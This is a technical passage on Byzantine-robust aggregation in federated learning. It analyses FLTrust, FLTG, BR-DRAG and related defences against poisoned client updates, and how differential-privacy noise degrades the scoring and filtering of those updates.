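4. It takes the weighted average and adds it to the model, multiplied by a learning rate.

In one formula, the combined update is

u = (1 / Σ t_i) · Σ t_i · (|r| / |u_i|) · u_i

The server's own update affects the weights and the length but isn't part of the average. For the four clients above, the trust weights are 0.9, 0.6, 0.1 and 0, which sum to 1.6. The table compares the resulting shares with those of simpler rules.

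| Rule | Cosine 0.9 | Cosine 0.6 | Cosine 0.1 | Cosine −0.8 | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 4 |
| Threshold at 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0 | 3 |
| Threshold at 0.5, or top 2 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| FLTrust | 56% | 37.5% | 6% | 0 | 2.2 |

The last column is the effective number of averaged updates:

N_eff = (Σ t_i)² / Σ t_i²

For FLTrust, this is 1.6² / 1.18, or about 2.2. If each update contains an independent error of the same length, the error in the weighted average is that length divided by √N_eff, just as in a plain average of N_eff updates. Graded weighting often reduces N_eff only a little. If 80 honest clients have cosines spread evenly between 0 and 0.4, N_eff is 60 with FLTrust but only 40 with a threshold of 0.2. But N_eff counts malicious updates too, so a high value doesn't mean the average is safe.

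The formula also guarantees something about direction:

r·u = |r|² · Σ t_i² / Σ t_i

This is positive as long as at least one client has a positive cosine, no matter how many are malicious. In the example it is 0.74 |r|². The combined update therefore never points away from the server's update. If the server's data are representative, a small enough step should lower the loss.

Cao and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the final model can be from the best one, for any number of malicious clients. The theorem assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural networks don't have, and server data drawn from the same distribution as the clients' data. Its central lemma is also weak, because even if r matches the true gradient exactly, the lemma allows an error twice as long as that gradient, which is enough to reverse the step. The inner product above supports the method better than this theorem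 does.

### An honest client with rare data, or a patient attacker

Suppose the client at 0.1 is honest and is the only one with pictures of a rare disease. With a threshold of 0.5, the model never learns from that client. FLTrust gives the client 6% of the weight in the average, about a fifth of what it would get if the three accepted clients had equal weights, so the model still learns about the disease, though slowly. However, the client's update could easily have had a cosine of −0.1, and FLTrust would then have excluded it. This kind of error seems to be common, since FLTrust also rejected honest clients when Dou and colleagues tested it without an attack.

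If the client at 0.1 is malicious, it gets the same 6% in every round. Graded weighting reduces the harm from misjudging an honest client, but it also gives a borderline attacker a steady share of the weight.

Even a small share of the weight can matter, because honest updates partly cancel. Suppose 18 honest clients send updates that each have a cosine of 0.1 with r, and the parts perpendicular to r are unrelated. Two malicious clients send identical updates with a cosine of 0.05. FLTrust gives the two attackers together about 5% of the weight. In units of |r|, the combined update moves 0.097 along r, and the attackers push it 0.053 perpendicular to r, more than half as far. The attackers can also push in the same direction every round.

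### What the 2020 experiments found

Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on six datasets, with 30 clients for phone-sensor readings, 40 for medical images and 100 for the others. In the standard setting, 20% of clients were malicious, the server had 100 clean examples, and every client took one local step per round. The attacks included label flipping, scaled backdoor updates and vectors optimised against a particular aggregation rule. The table gives error rates on CIFAR-10 with heterogeneous data.

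| Attack | Plain average | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 54% | 24% | 25% | 18% |
| Label flipping | 21% | 56% | 27% | 45% | 18% |
| Optimised against Krum | 24% | 90% | 52% | 64% | 18% |
| Optimised against trimmed mean and median | 81% | 51% | 72% | 75% | 20% |
| Optimised against FLTrust | 90% | 58% | 69% | 82% | 20% |

Across the six datasets, FLTrust's error under the untargeted attacks was at most 4 points above that of plain averaging without an attack. Scaled backdoors succeeded at most 3% of the time. Under the attack optimised against it, FLTrust remained robust with 40% to 60% of clients malicious, depending on the dataset.

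On heterogeneous MNIST data, FLTrust had an error of 5% without an attack, while training on the server's 100 examples alone gave an error of 21%, so the clients' updates helped. Without rescaling, FLTrust still withstood most attacks, but attackers who scaled up their updates raised the error to 94%. A version that shortened long updates but didn't stretch short ones had an error of 6% under every attack, so stretching made little difference.

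Keeping negative cosines as weights raised the error to 28% without an attack and to at least 90% with one. The paper says updates pointing away from r still do damage in this version. But a negative weight reverses such an update, so the more likely cause is dividing by the sum of the weights. In the four-client example, the sum without the cut-off is 0.8. A fifth update with a cosine of −0.79 would reduce it to 0.01 and make every existing weight 80 times as large.

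The attack optimised against FLTrust may also have been too weak. The attacker knows every update and adjusts its own vectors step by step to push the aggregated update away from where it would otherwise go. But it estimates each step from one random direction, which in a large model is almost at right angles to the best one. With only 100 such steps per malicious client, the search probably improved little on its starting point, the attack on the trimmed mean. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist.

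### What later tests found

The EnCAgg experiments included two attacks that Cao and colleagues had not used, the small coordinated shifts of *A Little Is Enough* and Min-Max. Min-Max shifts the honest average as far as possible while keeping the poisoned update no farther from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. FLTrust reached 80.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without an attack. With two malicious clients out of 20, its accuracy fell to 56.5% under the small shifts and 53.4% under Min-Max, and with 12 it fell to 20.2% and 19.0%. It still reached 79.4% against 12 clients using an attack designed for news recommendation, so a malicious majority was not enough by itself to defeat it.

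These results come from a paper that proposes a competing method, so an independent test would be more convincing. But they are consistent with the calculation above, in which coordinated updates with low positive cosines do damage out of proportion to their weight.

FLTrust also depends on how well the server's data represent the clients' data. Cao and colleagues varied the share of server examples that came from a single class. On CIFAR-10, where a balanced share is 10%, the error without an attack was still 18% when the share was 40%, but rose to 90% when the share was 80%. Under the attack optimised against FLTrust, the error was already 68% when the share was 60%.

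*FLTG* (Wen, Ai and colleagues, 2025) repeated this test on MNIST with identically distributed client data and got quite different results. The table also includes the FLTG method.

| Share of one class | Attack | FLTrust error, 2020 | FLTrust error, 2025 | FLTG error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Optimised against Krum | 89% | 9% | 9% |
| 60% | Optimised against FLTrust | 12% | 90% | 6% |
| 80% | Label flipping | 78% | 4% | 4% |
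| 100% | None | 34% | 65% | 8% |
| 100% | Label flipping | 84% | 90% | 87% |

In the repeated test, FLTrust was much more robust in two of these rows and much less robust in another. Both papers report that it fails when all the server's examples come from one class, but how much skew it tolerates short of that seems to depend on implementation details.

### FLTG: keep the filter, change the weights

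Because FLTrust favours clients whose data resemble the server's, FLTG uses the server's update only to filter clients and takes the weights from elsewhere:

1. The server excludes every client whose cosine with r is zero or negative, as in FLTrust.
2. Among the others, it finds the client whose update has the lowest cosine with the previous round's combined update. This client becomes the reference client.
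3. It gives every accepted client the weight 1 − cos(u_i, u_ref), where u_ref is the reference client's update.
4. It rescales the updates to the length of r and takes the weighted average.

The server treats the client whose update is farthest from the model's previous update as the most suspect, and it gives less weight to clients whose updates resemble that client's. The first round has no previous update, so the server uses FLTrust's weights instead.

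The reference client always gets a weight of zero because its cosine with itself is 1. Suppose the client at 0.1 in the example becomes the reference, and its cosines with the clients at 0.9 and 0.6 are 0.2 and 0.3. Those two clients get weights of 0.8 and 0.7, or 53% and 47% of the average. If the client at 0.1 is the honest one with rare data, its update doesn't count toward the average, although the method is meant for heterogeneous data.

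Other unusual clients get more weight. Updates in large models are often nearly at right angles to each other, which gives every accepted client except the reference a weight close to 1. FLTG is then nearly the same as a threshold at zero. It spreads weight more evenly than FLTrust, which probably explains FLTG's 8% error when all the server's data came from one class. The even weighting also lets a malicious client with a cosine just above zero get almost as much weight as an honest one.

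With balanced server data, FLTG's accuracy on MNIST was only about one percentage point higher than FLTrust's, both without an attack (96.8% versus 95.7%) and under the attack optimised against FLTrust. Wen and colleagues also report better results than FLTrust on heterogeneous CIFAR-10 data under Min-Max. They rescaled the 2020 results for Krum, the trimmed mean and the median instead of rerunning them, so their comparison provides no new evidence about these three rules.

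### Correcting an update instead of down-weighting it

The server can also change an update's direction and leave its weight alone. In *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2026), Xiao, Zhu and colleagues propose BR-DRAG, which replaces each update with a blend of the update and the server's own:

v = (1 − λ) · (|r| / |u|) · u + λ · r, with λ = c · (1 − cos(r, u))

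The constant c lies between 0 and 1, and the experiments used 0.5. The server then takes the plain average of the blended updates. For the four clients in the example, λ is 0.05, 0.2, 0.45 and 0.9, so the server's update makes up nine tenths of the blend for the client with similarity −0.8.

With c = 0.5, the part of v that lies along r has length

|r| · (1 + cos²(r, u)) / 2

No client can reduce this below half the length of r. The client with a cosine of 0.1 keeps 55% of its own update and has a quarter of the total weight, so its data contribute about 14% of the average, compared with 6% under FLTrust. This helps an honest client with rare data, but it also more than doubles the influence of a malicious client with the same cosine.

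The method relies heavily on the server's data. In the example, λ averages 0.4, so the server's own update makes up 40% of the combined update, whereas FLTrust leaves the server's update out of its average. This reliance may be why Xiao and colleagues gave the server 3,000 examples by default, 30 times as many as in the main FLTrust tests. Removing three classes from the server's dataset lowered accuracy.

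The tests used 40 clients, 30% or 60% of them malicious, and the server sampled ten clients per round. The attacks were random noise, sign reversal and label flipping, and the runs with 30% malicious clients also included Min-Max and a related attack called Min-Sum. On CIFAR-10 with sign reversal and 30% malicious clients, BR-DRAG's accuracy was 13.4 points higher than FLTrust's in one setting and 9.8 points higher in another.

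The size of this advantage is doubtful because the paper's formula for FLTrust is wrong. It replaces each client's direction with the server's and keeps the client's length, so long updates stay long. A separate comparison uses the correct direction and length but divides by the number of clients instead of the sum of the trust weights. In the four-client example, this makes each step 40% as long as FLTrust's, which could slow training even without an attack.

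### Scores accumulated over rounds

All these rules can use a client's past scores as well as its current one. FoolsGold adds up a client's updates, but a server can also keep a running average of scores:

T_i ← β · T_i + (1 − β) · s_i

Here s_i is the current score, T_i is the accumulated score, and β, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly old scores lose influence. Averaging reduces random variation. If a client's scores vary independently from round to round, β = 0.9 eventually reduces their standard deviation to 23% of its original value, so a gap of 1 standard deviation between honest and malicious clients becomes 4.4 standard deviations. Averaging doesn't help an honest client whose rare data give it a low score in every round, because its average is low too.

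Like other methods that use history, this one needs clients to take part repeatedly. The server also has to choose β, since the average is almost as noisy as a single score if β is too low, and a client that turns malicious keeps its good reputation for too long if β is too high. With β = 0.9, a client whose score drops to zero still has more than half its accumulated score after six rounds.

Zhang and colleagues warn that malicious clients may behave honestly in some rounds to earn trust. Suppose a client scores 0.4 when honest and 0 when attacking. If it attacks in one round out of four, its long-run average is 0.3, and with β = 0.9 its running average never falls below a threshold of 0.2. The server can prevent this by also requiring a good score in the current round, but then a good record no longer protects an honest client that has one bad round.

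## How added noise changes scores and weights

When clients add privacy noise to their updates before sending them, the server has to score vectors that are partly random. Honest clients add the noise as the protocol requires, but a Byzantine client can leave it out, add more, or send something that merely looks like it.

### Scores from noisy updates

Suppose an honest client sends u = a + z, where a is its update before noise, with length 1, and z is normal noise with standard deviation s in each of d = 10,000 coordinates. The results below are calculated from this model, not from experiments.

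The noise has a length of about s√d, so it is ten times as long as the update at s = 0.1 and a hundred times as long at s = 1. Both values of s are realistic. *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD* (Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) uses the Gaussian mechanism for one training step with sensitivity Δ = 2C/b, where C is the maximum norm of one example's gradient and b is the batch size. With C = 1, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.000001, s is 0.1 for a batch of 212 examples and 1 for a batch of 21. These values of ε and δ cover only one step, and each further step adds to the total privacy loss.

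Now let r be a clean reference vector of length 1, for instance a gradient from the server's own dataset. The inner product is

r·u = r·a + r·z

The first part is 1 if a points along r and −1 if it points the opposite way. The second part is a sum of 10,000 noise terms, each multiplied by one coordinate of r. The squares of those coordinates add up to 1, so the sum has standard deviation s for any number of coordinates d. The scores of an aligned and a reversed update therefore differ by 2 on average, or 2/s standard deviations, which is 20 at s = 0.1 and 2 at s = 1.

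If the server compares two noisy updates with each other, the noise enters three times:

u₁·u₂ = a₁·a₂ + a₁·z₂ + a₂·z₁ + z₁·z₂

The last term is the dot product of two noise vectors, and its standard deviation, s²√d, grows with model size. The whole score has standard deviation √(2s² + s⁴d), which is 1.01 at s = 0.1 and 100 at s = 1. The gap of 2 between aligned and reversed updates is therefore about 2 standard deviations at s = 0.1 and 0.02 at s = 1.

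The table gives the separation between aligned and reversed updates for these and three other scores.

| Score | s = 0.1 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Inner product with a clean reference | 20 | 2 |
| Cosine with a clean reference | 20 | 2 |
| Squared distance from a clean reference | 2.8 | 0.03 |
| Inner product with the average of 100 other noisy updates | 14 | 0.2 |
| Inner product with one other noisy update | 2 | 0.02 |

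With a threshold halfway between the groups, the server misjudges 16% of clients when the separation is 2 and about half of them when it is 0.02.

Distance separates honest from poisoned updates poorly even with a clean reference. Squared distance includes the term |u|², which the inner product does not, and noise makes this term fluctuate by about s²√(2d), which is 1.4 at s = 0.1 and 141 at s = 1. The server can first rescale all updates to the same length, which makes distance equivalent to the cosine and restores the separations of 20 and 2.

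The difference grows with model size. With a million parameters and s = 0.1, the separation for two noisy updates falls from 2 to 0.2, while the separation for a clean reference stays at 20. Averaging many other updates helps because their noise partly cancels, but the server has to leave the client's own update out of that average. At s = 1, including it in an average of 100 adds about 100 to the client's inner product, or about 400 if the client doubles its noise.

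A server without a clean reference can also score updates on only the coordinates that matter most. If 100 of the 10,000 coordinates account for half of a's squared length, comparing two updates on those 100 raises the separation from 2 to 7 at s = 0.1. At s = 1, the separation is only 0.1.

All these figures describe an easy case, in which poisoned updates point in exactly the wrong direction. In the earlier, harder example, honest cosines are around 0.3 and poisoned ones around 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each group. The separation is 4 without noise. With noise and a clean reference, it falls to 1.8 at s = 0.1 and to 0.2 at s = 1, where the server misjudges 46% of clients.

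### Why cosine thresholds fail

Noise hardly changes the average inner product with a clean reference, but it shrinks the cosine, because it makes u longer. A perfectly aligned update has an average cosine of

1 / √(1 + s²d)

This is about 0.1 at s = 0.1 and 0.01 at s = 1. The standard deviation is about 0.01 in both cases.

If all honest clients add the same amount of noise, cosine similarity ranks the clients in nearly the same order as the inner product does. The honest updates have nearly the same length (it varies by less than 1%), so the cosine is approximately the inner product divided by a constant. Top-k selection and rules that compare each client with the median therefore work as well with the cosine as with the inner product. A threshold at zero also separates the clients in the same way, because the two measures have the same sign.

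Any other fixed threshold can fail. Even a lenient-looking threshold of 0.1 rejects about half of the perfectly aligned clients at s = 0.1 and practically all of them at s = 1. The server knows s and d, so it can lower the threshold by the right factor, but it can't undo the change for each client separately because the length of the noise obscures the length of the original update.

For the same reason, the cosine no longer corrects for length. With noise at s = 0.1, an aligned update of length 1 has a cosine of 0.1, and one of length 0.1 has a cosine of 0.01. Among clients that add noise as instructed, it then makes almost no difference whether the inner product or the cosine is used.

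A malicious client can gain influence by skipping the noise. Suppose it sends a clean vector with a cosine of 0.2. At s = 1 the average honest cosine is 0.01, so FLTrust, which uses positive cosines as weights, gives the malicious client about 20 times the weight of a typical honest one. With 99 honest clients, that is about 16% of the total weight. FLTrust then rescales every update to the length of r, which shrinks the useful part of an honest update to about 1% of that length but leaves the malicious vector intact. In units of |r|, the honest clients together push the model 0.015 along r, while the malicious client pushes it 0.15 perpendicular to r.

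With the inner product, a clean vector of length 1 would score only 0.2, below the honest average of 1. But at s = 1, a length limit must be at least 100 to admit honest updates with their noise. A malicious client can then send a clean vector of length 100 in its own direction and score 20. The 2023 protocol by Xiang and colleagues removes much of this advantage by checking whether an upload has the length and distribution expected from the prescribed noise.

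### Weights that depend on the noise

Under graded weighting, noise also biases the average toward r, even if every client is honest. The server computes a client's weight from u and then multiplies u by that weight, so the noise in u affects both factors. A client gets a higher weight when its noise happens to point along r than when it points away from r, so the noise no longer cancels in that direction when the server averages the updates.

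Let x = r·u be a client's score, and let the weight be max(0, x). With many clients, the weighted average has this component along r:

E[max(0, x) · x] / E[max(0, x)]

where E is the average over clients and noise. When noise dominates, x is roughly normal with mean 0 and standard deviation s. The numerator is then s²/2 and the denominator s/√(2π), which gives

s · √(π/2) ≈ 1.25s

The combined update moves 1.25s towards the reference, although none of that movement comes from the clients' data. Adding clients does not reduce this bias. In a plain average of 1,000 clients, the noise along r has a standard deviation of 0.03s, about a fortieth of the bias.

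The same weights also reduce the effective number of averaged updates to 1/π of the total, or 32%, so the noise left in all other directions is 1.77 times as large as in a plain average.

Hard selection in the same round causes a milder form of the problem. If the server accepts every client with a positive score, half of the updates remain, and their noise averages 0.8s along r. This bias grows as the server accepts fewer clients, from 0.35s when it keeps the highest-scoring 80% to 1.75s when it keeps only the top 10%.

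The next table shows both rules at s = 1 for clients whose updates have a component of 1 or 0.1 along r before noise is added.

| Rule | Result along r, true value 1 | Result along r, true value 0.1 | Effective share of updates, true value 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1 | 0.1 | 100% |
| Accept positive scores | 1.29 | 0.84 | 54% |
| Weight by positive score | 1.78 | 1.30 | 35% |

When s = 0.1 and the true value is 1, weighting gives 1.01, so the problem is serious only when the noise is about as large as the signal or larger.

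A bias towards a good reference may lower the loss, since it moves the model in the direction computed from the server's data. But the server could have taken that step without any clients. If its dataset lacks a class or contains a systematic error, the bias pushes the model towards that gap or error in every round, and the clients' data have less influence to correct it. Graded weighting still suppresses clearly reversed updates better than a plain average does. At s = 1, an aligned client gets on average 13 times the weight of a reversed one, compared with 5 times under hard selection.

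The server can avoid the bias by computing the weights from data whose noise does not appear in the vectors it averages. If clients take part repeatedly, it can use scores from earlier rounds. It can also split the parameters into two random halves and weight each half by the score on the other, because the noise in different coordinates is independent. Splitting makes the scores somewhat less accurate. With a clean reference at s = 1, it reduces the separation between aligned and reversed updates from 2 to 1.4.

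### Limits on combining privacy with robustness

Guerraoui and colleagues asked whether existing robust rules keep their guarantees when every client adds noise. They consider a server that follows the protocol but may try to learn about the clients' data, and they fix the privacy budget of each step. Their starting point is the criterion from the paper on Krum, which requires the expected aggregate to point roughly along the true gradient. The known way to prove this for a rule is to show that honest updates don't vary too much:

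√(V + d · s²) / |g| ≤ k

Here g is the true gradient, V is the variance from sampling data, and k is a constant that depends on the rule, the number of clients and the number of Byzantine clients.

In the running example, the left side is at least 10 at s = 0.1 and at least 100 at s = 1. For Krum with 4 Byzantine clients among 20, k is about a tenth, so the condition fails by a factor of about 100 at s = 0.1 and about 1,000 at s = 1. The most tolerant rule in the study is minimum-diameter averaging (MDA), which averages the n − f updates whose largest distance from each other is smallest. Its k is (n − f)/(√8 · f), which in the example allows about 3 Byzantine clients in 100 at s = 0.1 and 3 in 1,000 at s = 1.

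A larger batch lowers s. To keep the condition satisfied as the model grows, b has to grow in proportion to √d, or the share of Byzantine clients has to shrink. For ResNet-50, an image classifier with 25.6 million parameters, Guerraoui and colleagues put the required batch at more than 5,000 examples per client. The exact requirement depends on the rule:

- Krum, the median and two related rules need b to grow at least like √(nd).
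- MDA tolerates a Byzantine share of at most order b/(√d + b).
- The trimmed mean tolerates a share of at most order b²/(d + b²).

This is weaker than a proof that privacy and robustness exclude each other, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. A rule that violates it may still work. Guerraoui and colleagues therefore add a second result for strongly convex losses, which covers any rule that meets the criterion itself. After T steps, the error can be of order

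d · ln(1/δ) / (T · b² · ε²)

whereas the bound without noise does not depend on d. However, the example behind the lower bound uses a hypothetical rule that outputs the noisy gradient of one honest client per step. A rule that averages many honest clients would do better. The factor d also appears in private training without any attacker, so this theorem doesn't isolate the cost of combining the two goals.

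Guerraoui and colleagues experimented with a very small model, a logistic regression with 69 parameters that recognises phishing websites. Five of the 11 clients were Byzantine and used either small coordinated shifts or inner product manipulation, and the server used MDA. With batches of 10, the noise hampered training even without an attack. With batches of 50, training withstood either the noise or the attacks alone, but the two together noticeably weakened the protection. With batches of 500, training withstood both together. The researchers describe the conflict as hard to resolve in practice, but not strictly impossible.

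The analysis excludes defences in which the server has its own dataset, on the grounds that they are not private. A small set of public or volunteered examples avoids that objection and lets the server score updates with an inner product whose noise doesn't grow with d. This helps only with scoring. Even if the server identified 100 honest clients perfectly, their average would contain a signal of length 1 and noise of length s√(d/100), which is 1 at s = 0.1 and 10 at s = 1.

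Four of the five researchers behind the 2021 paper returned to the question two years later with a different criterion. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, call the earlier one restrictive and study the final training error directly. Their privacy budget covers the whole exchange between a client and the server, and it protects single records. Each of n clients has m records, fewer than half of the clients are Byzantine, and G measures how much honest clients' gradients differ. Up to logarithmic factors, every private and robust algorithm has an error of at least order

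d/(ε²nm²) + (f/n) · 1/(ε²m²) + (f/n) · G²

The first term comes from privacy alone, the third from robustness alone, and the second from requiring both. The first term grows with the number of parameters, d, but the second does not. The second is f/d times the first, so with 20 attackers and 10,000 parameters it adds only 0.2% to the first. Large models are therefore harder to train privately, but attackers need not make this much harder.

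The lower bound holds for a squared loss, and the proof of its first term requires a very strict privacy budget. With 100 clients and 1,000 records each, ε must be below about 0.007. Allouah and colleagues say that a different proof would remove this restriction but give a somewhat weaker bound.

They also give an algorithm that reaches the bound for strongly convex losses, again up to a logarithmic factor. Clients clip and average their gradients, add noise, and send a running average over past steps, which smooths out some of the noise. For every possible group of n − f clients, the server measures how much the updates vary along the direction in which they vary most. It then averages the updates from the group with the smallest variation.

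A distance adds up the noise over all coordinates, which looking at one direction at a time avoids. In the running example with s = 1 and 100 clients, the noise has a total variance of 10,000 but a variance of only about 121 in its most variable direction. Upper bounds for familiar rules such as the coordinate-wise median have an extra factor of d in the joint term, so that term is about f times the privacy term instead of f/d times.

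The algorithm is too slow for large systems. With 4 attackers among 20 clients there are 4,845 groups to check, and with 20 among 100 there are about 5 × 10²⁰. Checking each group can take on the order of d³ steps. The result shows how small the unavoidable penalty is, but a practical server can't yet achieve it with this algorithm.

### Detecting attackers under noise

Zhu and Ling (2022), in *Bridging Differential Privacy and Byzantine-Robustness via Model Aggregation*, point out that Gaussian noise can make honest gradients indistinguishable from malicious ones. Suppose a malicious client adds the same kind of noise as everyone else but also shifts every coordinate by a tenth of s. The shift would be too small to notice in any single coordinate, but over 10,000 coordinates it has length 10s, which equals the length of the honest signal at s = 0.1 and is ten times as long at s = 1. If 10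 of 100 clients send the same shift, the average at s = 1 contains a shift of length 1 and an honest signal of length 0.9. A clean reference exposes a shift that points against r, but not one at right angles to r.

Zhu and Ling avoid filtering. Each client keeps its own model and sends only the sign of its difference from the global model in each coordinate, so every client has the same small influence per coordinate. For privacy, the client flips each sign with some probability. In their analysis, the effects of noise and attackers add up instead of multiplying. At ε = 1 per sign, a client flips 27% of its signs, which leaves 46% of the average signal. If one record can change k signs, the privacy budget is k times as large, so protecting a whole vector takes many more flips. Zhu and Ling also note that random flips make honest clients resemble attackers who flip signs on purpose.

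Experiments on detection have had mixed results. In *Can Differential Privacy Hinder Poisoning Attack Detection in Federated Learning?*, Aggarwal, Nair and colleagues (2025) trained models on two network-security datasets and on MNIST, with ten clients whose data had the same distribution. Up to three clients flipped labels or reversed and enlarged their model parameters. The server measured the distance between each noisy update and the average, split the distances into two clusters and rejected the updates in the smaller cluster.

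Adding more noise for stricter privacy reduced the difference in distance between malicious and honest clients. At ε = 0.1, the difference was 48% smaller on one network dataset and 81% smaller on the other. Aggarwal and colleagues nevertheless conclude that noise does not significantly hinder identification. In their plots, malicious clients still stand out under strong noise, but they measured identification accuracy over 100 runs with minimal noise. The error rate also can't be inferred from the smaller difference alone, because it depends on how much the distances vary within each group.

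The paper also tested the simpler task of detecting whether an attack was under way. The server checked for a rise in the global model's errors on a confidential test set. In 100 runs per dataset, with 30% of the data poisoned, this method was correct 96.5% to 98.5% of the time on MNIST and one network dataset, and 87.5% to 90.5% of the time on the other. The signal also weakened when ε fell from 10 to 0.1, by 33% and 41% on the two network datasets. Testing the global model avoids scoring individual noisy updates, but it doesn't identify the attacker.

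In two of the three tasks, adding noise lowered accuracy more than the label flipping that followed. On the harder network dataset, accuracy was 85.9% without noise, 72.6% with noise, and 68.9% with noise and label flipping. On MNIST, label flipping had the larger effect, and the corresponding accuracies were 92.1%, 91.8% and 85.5%.

Aggarwal and colleagues argue that noise affects identification less as models get larger. Their calculation divides each distance by the number of parameters, which shrinks both the noise and the signal. If a model becomes 100 times as large and the malicious deviation keeps its length, the signal falls by a factor of 100 and the noise by only a factor of 10. A larger model therefore helps identification only if the deviation grows with it. In a further experiment, networks with more parameters reached higher test accuracy under noise and label flipping, but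 this does not show that the server detected more attackers.

*Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning With Malicious Clients and Honest-but-Curious Servers* (Le, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes DPAD, a detector that uses density instead of distance from an average. DPAD reduces the noisy updates to two dimensions, runs a variant of DBSCAN on them, and treats those outside the cluster as malicious. The idea is that noise changes the density around each point only slightly, so the honest cluster keeps its shape.

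Whether this holds depends on the amount of noise and on how the server chooses the two dimensions. The noise has standard deviation s along any direction chosen independently of the updates, however large the model is. But if the server chooses the directions along which the noisy updates vary most, those directions may reflect only noise. In the running example with s = 1 and 100 clients, 10 of them reversed, noise alone produces a direction with a variance of about 121, while the difference between the honest and the reversed clients accounts for a variance of 0.36.

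Le and colleagues also reduce the noise by having each client replace only the parts of its update that are expected to improve the model and resend the rest from the previous round. The resent values reveal nothing new because the server has already seen them. The paper reports that this cuts the noise by 35% and that accuracy stays about the same as in models trained without an attack. This is encouraging for the whole system, but it doesn't show how well density clustering separates noisy updates, because final accuracy also depends on the noise reduction.

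### Adding noise after the filter

FLAME, the clustering defence mentioned earlier, adds noise after filtering, to blur any backdoor that got past the filter. The server clusters the noiseless updates by cosine and rejects the outliers, so the noise doesn't make the scores less accurate. It then clips the remaining updates to the median length, averages them, and adds noise to the resulting model. Clipping limits how far a surviving backdoor can move the model, so the server needs to add less noise.

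Differential privacy can limit backdoors because it allows one client to change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, ignoring δ. With ε = 0.5, an outcome with a probability of 1% could rise to about 1.6%. For k colluding clients the factor is e^(kε), which is about 148 for ten clients at the same ε, so the guarantee is useless. Weak noise may still help in practice. Aggarwal and colleagues cite earlier work in which clipping and weak noise mitigated poisoning without reducing the model's overall accuracy.

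The server sees every client's update before FLAME adds noise, so the noise doesn't hide the updates from the server. It could protect clients from people who see only the published model, but that requires a limit on how far one client can move the filtered average. A filter can make this distance large, because a small change in one update may cause the server to accept a different group of clients.

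*Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2026) analyses this arrangement as a privacy method. It assumes that clients trust the server, which combines their updates with a trimmed mean and adds noise to the result. The method protects a client's entire dataset instead of a single record. When the server adds the noise once, the average contains much less noise than when every client adds its own for the same level of protection. With plain averaging and 100 clients, the noise is a tenth as large.

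Even so, there is a limit. For any such algorithm, the worst-case squared gradient norm at the final model is at least of order

(f/n) · G² + (1 + f/n) · d · G² · ln(1/δ) / (ε² · (n − f)²)

The joint cost is the part of the second term that comes from f/n. Unlike the joint term for record-level privacy with an untrusted server, it contains d, but it is f/n times the privacy cost next to it, so it is less than half as large. The number of records per client does not appear because, in the worst case, all of a client's records are identical and more of them add no information.

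The bound assumes that honest clients' data differ (G > 0) and that ε is below 1. Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues give an algorithm that matches the bound for strongly convex losses, apart from constants and a factor that measures how much the loss's curvature varies. For non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, a gap remains.

The algorithm depends on reducing how far one client can move the output. Before combining the updates, the server blends each one with the previous round's published result, which is already private. This pulls the updates closer together, so the server needs less noise. If the server skips this step, the bound for non-convex losses grows without limit as training continues.

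The tests used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with 1,000 clients, 250 of them Byzantine. Each client held images of only two classes, and the attacks included small coordinated shifts and inner product manipulation. The trimmed mean was among the best of several robust rules without privacy and consistently the best with it. The only other rule to reach a useful accuracy within the framework was centred clipping, which limits how far each update can pull the average away from a central point. For both rules, one client's influence shrinks as the number of clients grows. The guaranteed limit on that influence does not shrink in this way for the coordinate-wise median or the geometric median, so the server has to add much more noise when it uses them.

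## A protocol that scores noisy updates by inner product

Xiang and colleagues designed their 2023 protocol for a server that receives noisy updates. They argue that such a server should score updates by inner product instead of cosine similarity and give each update a weight of 1 or 0 instead of a graded weight.

Clients add the noise themselves, so it protects individual examples even from the server. The attacker wants to ruin the model's overall accuracy. It knows the honest clients' data, their updates and the server's rules, but not the server's own dataset, which has two labelled examples per class (20 for the MNIST digits). The server is also given a lower bound γ on the share of the n clients that are honest, and γ may be below one half.

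### What each client sends

In each round, a client does the following:

1. It draws a small batch, 16 examples in the experiments, and computes a separate gradient for each example.
2. It mixes each gradient with its own previous update in a ratio of nine to one, as a form of momentum.
3. It rescales each of these vectors to length 1 and adds them up.
4. It adds normal noise with standard deviation s to every coordinate and divides the result by the batch size.

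The figures below leave out the last division, so an honest update is u = a + z, where a is the sum of 16 unit vectors and z is the noise. Changing one example changes a by at most 2. Normalising limits the sensitivity in this way, so the client needs no clipping threshold.

The noise is much longer than the signal. The MNIST network has 21,802 parameters, and s is 0.79 at ε = 2, so the noise has a length of about 117, while the signal a has a length of at most 16. Earlier work used large batches to reduce the effect of the noise. Xiang and colleagues keep batches small because their first test works only if noise dominates each update. The model can still learn because the noise partly cancels across clients and rounds, and they found that 10 to 20 honest clients were enough.

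The learning rate is also easier to choose when the noise dominates. According to their convergence bound, the best rate is inversely proportional to s, so one can tune it at one privacy level and rescale it for the others. On MNIST, the same base rate was best at every privacy level they tried.

### Stage one: checking the noise

The server first checks whether an update looks like the prescribed noise. If it is nearly all noise, its squared norm is close to s²d, with a standard deviation of s²√(2d). The server accepts the update only if

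s²d − 3s²√(2d) ≤ |u|² ≤ s²d + 3s²√(2d)

For the MNIST network at ε = 2, this allows lengths from 115.0 to 118.3.

The second check is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which treats the d coordinates of the update as a sample. For every value x, it compares the share of coordinates below x with the share expected under a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The largest difference is the test statistic. The server rejects the update if genuine noise would produce a difference at least this large less than 5% of the time. With 21,802 coordinates, this means the server rejects differences above about 0.9 percentage points. It replaces a rejected update with zeros.

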